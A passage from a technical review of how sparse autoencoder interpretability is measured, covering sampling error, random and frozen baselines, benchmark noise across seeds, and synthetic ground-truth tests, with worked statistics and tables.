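| All 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial | 0.008 |

The table is weaker evidence for their choice than it appears, because the designs require different numbers of judgements. Thirty neurons with all their data require at least 300, while three trials on each of 80 neurons require only 240. The figure for 60 neurons also understates the error for a larger population, because any 60 of the 80 will have an average close to that of all 80. The published figures suggest that individual neurons' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the average of 60 neurons drawn from a population of thousands would have a standard error of about 0.013, twice the figure in the table.

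A general argument makes a better case for testing more components. If researchers test *n* randomly chosen components *m* times each, the variance of the average is

σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nm*)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the components' true scores and σ_w is the standard deviation of repeated judgements of one component. More trials reduce only the second term, while more components reduce both. The pilot suggests values of roughly 0.10 for σ_b and 0.34 for σ_w. With 800 judgements, testing 800 components once gives a standard error of 0.013, testing 80 components ten times gives 0.016, and testing 20 components forty times gives 0.025.

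This assumes that every judgement costs the same. If each new component also has a fixed cost, such as that of making a synthetic image or writing a description, a few trials per component become worthwhile. The best number of trials per component is (σ_w / σ_b) × √(cost of a new component / cost of a trial). With the pilot's values, this is three or four if a new component costs the same as a trial.

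Testing many components with only a few trials each gives a good estimate of their average accuracy but a poor picture of the distribution. Suppose every component in a set has a true accuracy of 65 percent on the intruder test. With one trial each, about 65 percent of the components would score 100 percent and the rest would score zero. With ten trials each, about 26 percent would still score at least 80 percent, even though all the components are equally good. Researchers need repeated trials of each component to estimate the share above a threshold or to decide which components to trust. One solution is to test every component in a large random sample once and then retest a random part of the sample many times, which shows how much of the spread comes from real differences between components.

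## Random and untrained baselines

If the components of an SAE average 0.87 on an interpretability test, the score may come from something the network learned, something the SAE learned, or regularities already in the text, however well the average was sampled. A random baseline repeats the measurement with one of these sources randomized. If the score hardly changes, the original score is not evidence that the randomized source contributed to it.

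### What each baseline tests

| What is random | What researchers still train | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| The components' directions | The network | The decomposition finds better directions than chance does |
| The network's weights | The SAE | The components reflect what the network learned |
| The token embeddings, new at every occurrence | The network and the SAE | The test gives low scores when the inputs carry no information about the text |
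| The SAE's writing vectors (frozen decoder) | The network and the SAE's reading vectors | The SAE has to learn what each component writes |
| The SAE's reading vectors (frozen encoder) | The network and the SAE's writing vectors and thresholds | The SAE has to learn when each component fires |

Random directions take the least compute of any baseline, but like a principal component, a random direction scores above zero on roughly half of all inputs, which is too many for a detection test. To compare them with an SAE, researchers can use as many random directions as the SAE has components and keep only the few highest scores on each token, so that both have the same L0.

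A token's embedding is the vector that represents it before the first layer, and it is normally the same wherever the token occurs. Replacing it with fresh noise at each occurrence removes almost everything that connects the activations to the text, so a good test should give scores at chance level. This baseline checks that the test can give low scores, as the uninformative example images did for the forced-choice test.

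An SAE can beat random directions but score no better on a trained network than on an untrained one. In that case, it has found real structure, but the structure may have nothing to do with the network's training.

### Components from networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained version of each model with four others:

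- the model at initialisation, before any training ("step 0")
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random embedding at every occurrence

The second and third versions preserve the size of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from their size at initialisation. All the SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active components per token and 64 times as many components as the activations have dimensions. Heap and colleagues picked 100 components at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and then to perform the fuzzing test.

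In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

Heap and colleagues also found that components of the trained and randomised models differed in token entropy, which is low for components tied to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise. For example, the top examples of one component in layer 20 of a fully randomised model all involved the token "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. By contrast,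 a component in layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

Plotting entropy against fuzzing score for individual components showed the difference between the trained and randomised models more clearly. In the randomised models, components with high entropy, meaning that they fired on many different tokens, tended to have low scores. Only the trained model also had high-entropy components that still fitted their descriptions and so scored highly, and the average score does not reveal them.

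But low entropy doesn't show that a component came from an untrained network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random seeds. Descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9 percent of the components that almost never reappeared in another run, compared with 11.3 percent of those that nearly always reappeared. An SAE on a trained network therefore contains both simple, spelling-based components and more abstract ones, and its average score depends on the mixture. Entropy is also only a rough measure of abstraction, because a component that fires on many unrelated tokens has high entropy too, as the control's components did.

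### Why other comparisons found a gap

Earlier work had reached a different result. According to Heap and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEs on trained models generally score significantly higher on SAEBench than SAEs on randomly initialised models, except on targeted probe perturbation.

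Model size probably explains part of the disagreement with the one-layer result, since Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest model. But their dictionaries grew with the models, from about 33,000 to about 262,000 components. They suggest that components become more specific as dictionaries grow, which would make the test easier for every version. Testing dictionaries of the same size on small and large models would separate the two explanations.

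The disagreement with SAEBench is smaller than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues used Pythia-1B for this comparison, and the SAE for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than the SAE for the randomly initialised one. Most of the large gaps came from measures that use labelled concepts, such as sparse probing. Such concepts are harder to read from a randomly initialised network's activations, even with a probe that uses all the activations, so its SAE starts at a disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed most of their measures to compare SAEs on the same model.

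Sample size may also matter. If individual components' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02 when each average covers 100 components, and less than 0.01 when each covers 1,000, the usual number in SAEBench. A real difference of 0.02 would therefore be easy to miss in one of Heap and colleagues' comparisons and fairly easy to detect in SAEBench. The scoring method is a less convincing explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used detection and Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but Heap and colleagues found similar scores with detection.

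These results are all consistent with the idea that training adds abstract components, which are easy to detect with labelled concepts but hard to detect from average automated interpretability scores.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, leaving the network intact and restricting what the SAE could learn. They used three designs:

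- In the *frozen decoder*, the writing vectors keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the writing vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the reading vectors keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns the thresholds and writing vectors.

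The paper's abstract compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is the share of 100 texts that GPT-4o-mini classifies correctly from a component's description. Half of the texts activate the component, so guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing is SAEBench's version of *RAVEL*.

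The baseline interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The table covers only BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. The interpretability scores come from a single run, and the other scores are averages over three seeds.

| Design | Interpretability | Probing, 1 component | Probing, 5 components | Editing | Variance explained |
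|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Frozen encoder | about 30% of components above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The frozen decoder in this table also contains some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew its vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, because this worked better than drawing them evenly from all directions. With evenly drawn vectors, the decoder explained only 43 percent of the variance and scored 0.67 on probing.

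The fully frozen designs did much worse on editing than their raw scores suggest, because the scale does not start at zero. In *RAVEL*, making no intervention would score about 0.48. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, a frozen decoder on Llama 3 8B, explained none of the variance and probed at exactly chance level but still scored 0.485 on editing, so their scores start at a similar level. If scores for Gemma also start at about 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved roughly a quarter of the trained SAE's gain above that level, and the frozen encoder about two thirds.

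The same problem affects the two other settings that Korznikov and colleagues tested, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Every design in both settings, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing. The baselines match the trained SAEs because hardly any of the SAEs can be used to edit the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether trained SAEs were significantly better than each frozen variant, across three settings and two SAE types. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The authors describe the gap as not significant in roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but the count is 19 of 60, or nearly a third. Since the trained SAEs were significantly better in most comparisons, the claim that the frozen baselines as a group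 "match" them is too strong. The results better support the claim that the gaps are often small, particularly for the soft-frozen decoder.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. If *r* is the random starting vector, training can move it to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any vector of unit length at right angles to *r*. Training chooses *u* freely. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, almost any direction worth finding is nearly at right angles to *r* already. A soft-frozen vector can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any direction it needs. A purely random vector typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given direction, and even the best of 73,728 random vectors, the size of the dictionary, reaches only about 0.09.

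Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to find the network's true features. They calculate that the chance that an arbitrary direction lies within the permitted range of any starting vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a similarity of 0.8 or more with such a direction, but not a similarity of 0.6, which is possible for almost any direction.

They repeated the experiment with stricter limits, and the results below show how much this freedom matters. The last row adds the frozen decoder, whose evenly drawn vectors cannot move at all.

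| Minimum similarity to start | Size of the free part | Variance explained | Probing, 1 component | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that editing performance barely drops as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But it drops sharply when the vectors are completely fixed. The small learned part of each vector seems to account for much of the editing performance.

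Probing shows no such fall because it uses only the components' scores. These depend on the reading vectors, which the SAE learns freely in every row of the table. Automated interpretability also depends on when a component fires, so freezing the decoder, softly or completely, leaves the most relevant part of the SAE trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline for an interpretability score, and it did much worse than the fully trained SAE. About 70 percent of its components scored 0.7 or less, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

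Korznikov and colleagues followed one SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, when most writing vectors had barely moved, and 0.86 by the end. They suspect that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to a random dictionary. If so, a soft-frozen SAE resembles an ordinary SAE that stopped learning early, and its high scores suggest that current measures detect little of how the writing vectors change later in training.

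### What a near-tie can mean

One reading is that the measures are too weak. Korznikov and colleagues favour it, partly because SAEs in a separate synthetic experiment reconstructed their inputs well but missed most of the true features. An experiment by Heap and colleagues also supports it. They trained a deliberately poor SAE on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many components as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its automated interpretability scores were similar. The measures do detect some differences, though. Scores fell to chance when tokens had no consistent embeddings, and the TAPAScore, Klotz and colleagues' test with edited images, dropped almost to zero for an untrained SAE.

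Another possibility is that the inputs are already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives each token the same embedding every time, which later layers carry forward. Heap and colleagues show why random weights need not destroy this structure. If the activations are *X* = *ZD*, with most of the scores in *Z* equal to zero, then multiplying them by a weight matrix *W* gives

*XW* = *Z*(*DW*)

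The directions change, but the sparse scores stay the same, so an SAE can recover them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that these steps did not remove the sparse structure and could make activations easier to describe with few components. This also happened with plain Gaussian inputs, so the network's architecture may add some sparsity. They leave open whether this added sparsity or the sparsity preserved from the input matters more in language models.

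If this account is right, the "Stark" component is interpretable, but it detects a property of the text and is not evidence of what the network learned. The sparsity of the inputs may also explain why an earlier study of chess-playing networks found a clear advantage for trained weights. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a word is.

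Sparse inputs are a better explanation for Heap and colleagues' results than for those of Korznikov and colleagues, who used trained networks throughout. A more relevant possibility for frozen SAEs is that random dictionaries are themselves useful, because a trained encoder can learn which few of the tens of thousands of fixed directions to combine on each token. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't claim to have confirmed it. They also note that chance matches in such a large dictionary raise sparse probing scores.

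*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a task for which random directions are enough. The researchers used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, beyond the variation between training runs. When they replaced the SAE with random directions, matching its 32,768 components and its L0 of about 50, they detected the change just as clearly. They concluded that detecting the change is not evidence about the SAE's components, and that anyone who only wants to detect it can skip training an SAE.

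These readings can all be true at once, but a combined experiment would help separate them. Researchers could train ordinary and frozen-encoder SAEs on both a trained and a randomised network, then score all four the same way. If sparse inputs were the main cause, an ordinary SAE should score well on either network, and a frozen encoder should score clearly worse on both. If the measure were too weak, all four scores should be close.

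None of the interpretations implies that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what trained networks have learned.

### Reporting a score relative to its baseline

The same gap can look large or negligible depending on the scale. For example, if the trained SAE has an interpretability score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen baseline has 0.87, the baseline's score is 3 percent lower, and its margin over guessing is 92 percent of the trained SAE's. But the judge's error rate is 23 percent lower for the trained SAE, at 10 percent compared with 13 percent. Researchers should therefore publish both raw scores and the chance level so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

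When scores from different tests need a common scale, a reasonable choice is

relative gain = (*s* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

where *s* is the score, *b* is the baseline's score and *c* is the best achievable score. In this example it is 0.03 / 0.13, or 0.23. The result becomes unstable when *b* is close to *c*, and it depends on which baseline supplies *b*, so the report has to name the baseline and say which parts of it were random.

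The gap also needs an error estimate. On sparse probing, the trained SAE scored 0.721 with a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, and the frozen decoder scored 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The difference is 0.029, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. This interval includes both zero and a difference nearly three times the observed one, so a non-significant result from three seeds is weak evidence that a baseline matches a trained SAE.

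Random baselines vary between draws, so one draw is not enough to show what chance produces. The fine-tuning study used a single set of random directions, so it claims only that the detection does not require a trained dictionary, not that any random set would work. Choosing the best of several baselines after seeing the scores can overstate what chance produces, because it favours whichever baseline was luckiest. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three of their baseline designs on the same data and settings, using several seeds where possible, and reading the gap from the baselines separately for each measure.

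Averages can also hide components that clearly exceed the baseline. Researchers can check for these by counting how many trained components score above the baseline's 95th percentile. By definition, about 5 percent of baseline components score that high. If 30 percent of trained components do, training has produced a substantial group of better components, even if the two averages are close. This count does not help when nearly every component in both sets scores close to the maximum. In that case, researchers need a harder test or a second measure, such as token entropy.

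## Measurement noise and known ground truth

The average score of a set of components can change when researchers sample different components or texts, query the judge again, retrain the SAE from another random start, or move to another layer or model. An error estimate measures only the variation from the steps they repeated.

### What an error bar covers

Suppose researchers score 200 components from each of two methods, and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

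√(0.1²/200 + 0.1²/200) = 0.01

A difference of 0.03 is then three standard errors from zero, and would probably appear again in another sample of 200 components from each set. But only one set was trained with each method, so the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Suppose also that retraining shifts each method's mean with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error becomes √(0.01² + 2 × 0.02²) = 0.03, and the same difference is now only one standard error from zero. Scoring 2,000 components per method instead of 200 lowers the error only to 0.028. Training each method five times and scoring 40 components per run lowers it to 0.016, with the same total amount of scoring as the original design.

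With *R* training runs, the earlier formula for the variance of a mean, with *n* components per run and *m* trials per component, gains a first term:

σ_r²/*R* + σ_b²/(*Rn*) + σ_w²/(*Rnm*)

where σ_r is the standard deviation between training runs, and σ_b and σ_w are those between components and between repeated trials. Only more runs reduce the first term.

The *unit of replication* is whatever researchers must repeat independently to support a claim. To claim that one particular SAE is more interpretable than another, they can repeat the measurement across components. To claim that one SAE design is better than another, they have to repeat the training. To make a claim about language models in general, they need to test several models. Ten layers of one model are weaker evidence than ten models, because each layer's residual stream contains most of the previous layer's. Repeated answers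 from one judge reveal its inconsistency but not its bias, because the same bias would affect every answer.

PCA returns the same axes every time it runs on the same data, so its scores change between runs only if the data or the scoring changes. An SAE's scores also vary with its random seed. A fair comparison needs SAEs trained with several seeds and principal components computed on several samples of activations.

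### Pairing, resampling and counting comparisons

Suppose one method scores 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.77 and 0.70 on five layers, and another scores 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.66 on the same layers. If researchers treat these as ten unrelated numbers, the difference of 0.028 between the means has a standard error of 0.038. If they calculate the difference on each layer and average those differences, the standard error is 0.004, because both methods score high or low on the same layers. Researchers can pair results by layer, text or labelled concept, but not by component, since an SAE component doesn't naturally correspond to any one principal component.

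A bootstrap estimates error by resampling the data. In a paired bootstrap, researchers draw five layers with replacement, take the difference between the two methods' scores on each drawn layer, and average the differences. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages forms the confidence interval.

A hierarchical bootstrap resamples training runs with replacement, then components within each drawn run, then trials within each component. Pooling all the components first would treat 1,000 components from one run as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the method, making the confidence interval too narrow. Even the hierarchical version is unreliable with very few runs. With three runs, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and the estimated variance between runs is on average two thirds of what it should be. Fixing this requires more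 training runs rather than more redraws.

Comparing methods on many metrics raises the same problem as comparing many networks. With 34 independent metrics, two identical methods have an 83 percent chance of at least one false difference at the 5 percent level. The Holm correction, which Zimmermann and colleagues used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/34, or about 0.0015, the next smallest with 0.05/33, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The number of tests has to include metrics and settings that researchers tried but left out of the paper.

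### Scoring the same SAE five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six evaluations from SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. They include SCR and TPP, which remove components and measure the effect on probes. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on one SAE, a 65,000-component dictionary from the public Gemma Scope collection for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Because the SAE stayed the same, any spread in its scores is reseed noise.

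If one score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only an estimate of *s*, so Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95 percent limit is 2.776. The minimum reliable difference between two SAEs scored once each is therefore

2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
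|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 component | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 components | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 1 component | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 components removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 components removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

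For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The steadiest probing measure is sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of the probe's sparsity penalty by cross-validation.

The overall *RAVEL* score varies much less across seeds than its two parts, cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. A seed that raised one part must usually have lowered the other. Anyone who reports the parts separately needs to allow a much larger margin for noise.

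In automated interpretability, each new seed also draws a new sample of 1,000 components. When Chanin kept the sample fixed, the standard deviation on this SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that sampling contributed more noise than the judge did. On a 16,000-component SAE for the same layer, fixing the sample made no visible difference.

These thresholds may not hold for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurement on that smaller Gemma SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, and reports that the standard deviations vary by up to about twofold, but the paper's tables show a wider range. For TPP with 50 components removed, the standard deviation ranges from 0.003 on the Llama SAE to 0.025 on the smaller Gemma SAE, so the threshold ranges from 0.012 to 0.098. For SCR with 500 components removed, the threshold for the GPT-2 SAE is about 0.24, above its mean score of 0.22.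 The standard deviations are also imprecise because each comes from only five runs. Chanin estimates that the true value could be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured one.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin's text gives about 1.6*s* for three seeds per SAE and 1.0*s* for five, but the paper's formula gives about 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*, and the larger figures are safer to use. None of these thresholds accounts for the variation from retraining an SAE, so a difference of 0.02 in automated interpretability would be good evidence that two particular SAEs differ, but much weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

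### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest activations across a batch of tokens, and two were Matryoshka SAEs. Each pair had one SAE with 50 active components per token and one with 100.

Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretability scores improved as training went on. TPP scores also rose with ten or fewer components removed, but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more removed. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of ten, and for the Matryoshka SAEs at 50 or more.

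Chanin argues that the declining scores imply an absurd conclusion, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This slightly overstates the result, because the fitted slopes start after the first 100 million tokens and so compare less training with more. The argument also assumes that training improves every property worth measuring. Later training might spread a concept over more components and make it harder to remove, as Karvonen and colleagues suspected of wider dictionaries. A falling score is a strong reason to suspect the metric, but we need a case with a known right answer to check whether the SAE has actually become worse.

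The scores also fluctuated between checkpoints. For automated interpretability, the spread between the four SAEs' averages was only 1.8 times this fluctuation, although the SAEs were very different. The ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 14 for reconstruction error.

### Winners that change with the seed

Researchers more often compare SAEs that differ in one setting, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, using three random seeds for each variant. The audit splits the variation in each of 34 metrics into variation between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

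| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 component | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 component | 5% | 71% | 24% |

One-component sparse probing scores vary modestly when the same SAE is rescored with a new seed, but 71 percent of their variation here came from the training seed. Repeated scoring of one SAE cannot detect variation from the training seed.

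In simulations with pure noise, the share between variants exceeded 20 percent less than once in a thousand trials. Seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 20 percent, far more than multiple testing would produce. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and one is the proportion of components that are alive. Excluding such basic measures, only three of the remaining 28 metrics separated the variants reliably: sae-probes with one component, sae-probes with five, and the overall *RAVEL* score.

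Nine of the 34 metrics ranked a different variant best for each of the three seeds, including one-component sparse probing and both SCR and TPP with ten components removed. About 13 would be expected to do so by chance, because three random picks from four variants all differ 37.5 percent of the time. Chanin acknowledges that the count is an illustration and not independent evidence. Another nine metrics ranked the same variant best every time, compared with about two expected by chance, so some of them contain a stable signal.

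The metrics also gave different rankings, with an average correlation of 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones.

A metric may fail to separate the variants because they are about equally interpretable. The variation between checkpoints also includes real improvement during training, so for any metric that improves, the other sources make up a smaller share of the total. Either way, if someone trained each variant once and published the winner, its lead would often be due to the random seed.

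### Activations built from known features

To learn whether a metric tracks quality, researchers need activations whose true components they know, so they make their own. They choose a list of feature directions *f_i*, decide at random which features are active in each sample, and add them up:

*x* = Σ *c_i f_i* + *b*

Here *c_i* is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero in most samples, and *b* is a constant. The SAE sees only *x*.

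*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has a standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few features are common, but most are rare, and on average 34 are active at a time. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two branches from the same parent are never active together. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 components, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same to be true of SAEs on real language models.

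Two scores compare the SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs components with features, one to one, so as to maximise the average cosine similarity between their directions:

MCC = (1/*K*) Σ |cos(*d_j*, *f_i*)|

The sum runs over the matched pairs, *d_j* is a component's writing vector, and *K* is the number of pairs. Without one-to-one matching, two components can be matched to the same feature, which can inflate the score. For example, if component A has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with features 1 and 2, and component B has 0.85 and 0.10, then matching each component to its nearest feature pairs both with feature 1 and gives an average of 0.875. One-to-one matching pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, which gives an MCC of 0.825.

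In this benchmark, a dictionary of random directions has an MCC of roughly 0.15 rather than zero, because a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest feature.

The second score, firing F1, accounts for when a component fires, which MCC does not. It is the F1 score of the component's firings as a detector of the feature it matches best.

The best SAE in the benchmark, a Matryoshka SAE, recovered the features with an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Each probe had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, while an SAE component counted as firing whenever its score was above zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most common features, which may not be the ones the SAE's components matched.

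Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. These SAEs choose components one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, increasing their overlap, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit the overlap.

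### Which benchmarks follow the truth

Because the features were known, Chanin could check the benchmarks by rebuilding three SAEBench tests with synthetic labels. For example, a sparse probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active. The tests were run on 35 SAEs trained on this synthetic data, with five designs at seven levels of L0. The table gives rank correlations between each test's score and MCC. "Few", "medium" and "many" mean 1, 4 and 16 components for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed components for TPP and SCR.

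| Test | Few | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth reasonably well at every setting but left little room to distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 components, nearly all the trained SAEs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

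With the usual ten components removed, TPP had no relation to MCC, and its correlation with firing F1 was −0.69. TPP matched MCC more closely when more components were removed, but the match was closer still for rare features that an SAE of this size was not expected to learn. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to the mixing of features inside components.

SCR did well at its usual setting, but its results reversed when more components were removed. One possible reason is that a good SAE keeps the unwanted attribute in a few components, so removing 500 also destroys much else. Chanin also scored a perfect decomposition, whose components were the true features and whose activation scores were exactly right. Even with ten components removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The choice of setting can't easily explain this result, and it supports the recommendation to stop using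 SCR and TPP to grade SAEs.

The correlations are less certain than they would be with 35 independent SAEs. The seven SAEs of each design have neighbouring L0 levels and resemble one another, so the number of independent cases is closer to five than to 35. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when the features' frequencies or strengths changed, and calls this more than sampling noise. But each of those correlations comes from only five trained SAEs. Rank correlations computed from five pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variation may be mostly noise.

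Automated interpretability and *RAVEL* need real language, so synthetic features cannot test them. Chanin instead damaged a real SAE in a known way by shuffling its writing vectors, so that each component kept its firing pattern but wrote something unrelated. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing hardly changed, while *RAVEL* fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores therefore cannot verify what a component writes.

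### Good reconstruction from the wrong components

Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment before testing their frozen SAEs. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 components and a target L0 of 20. The SAEs so had the right size and sparsity, which nobody can arrange for a real network.

When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate firing threshold for each component) and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

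The contrast was greater when all features were equally common. TopK then recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK explained roughly two thirds of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a component with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active components leaves training less freedom to reconstruct the activations some other way.

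The experiment is strong evidence that explained variance cannot show whether a set of components is correct. The recovery figures look better if common features count for more, because the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of all firings, and the most common 43 percent produce about 99 percent. TopK's result would be close to complete for someone who wants to know what a network usually represents, but all four results would be poor for someone looking for a rare dangerous concept.

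### What synthetic data leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when the features really are separate directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because real activations differ from the synthetic ones in ways that could make the task easier as well as harder. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they occur together. The result may depend on the values chosen for the benchmark, as TopK's fall from 99.9 to 43 percent shows.

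The simple model also assumes that every feature is a single direction. Some concepts may need several dimensions. For example, the days of the week would need two if a network arranged them in a circle. No single component could then capture the feature, and one-to-one matching would penalise any SAE that divided the circle reasonably.

Synthetic features also have no meaning. Each is a random direction with a firing rule, so people cannot judge whether it makes sense. A high MCC is evidence that a method finds the features used to build the data, but it does not measure whether people could interpret the parts of a real network. A method could recover those parts perfectly and still produce components that nobody can describe.

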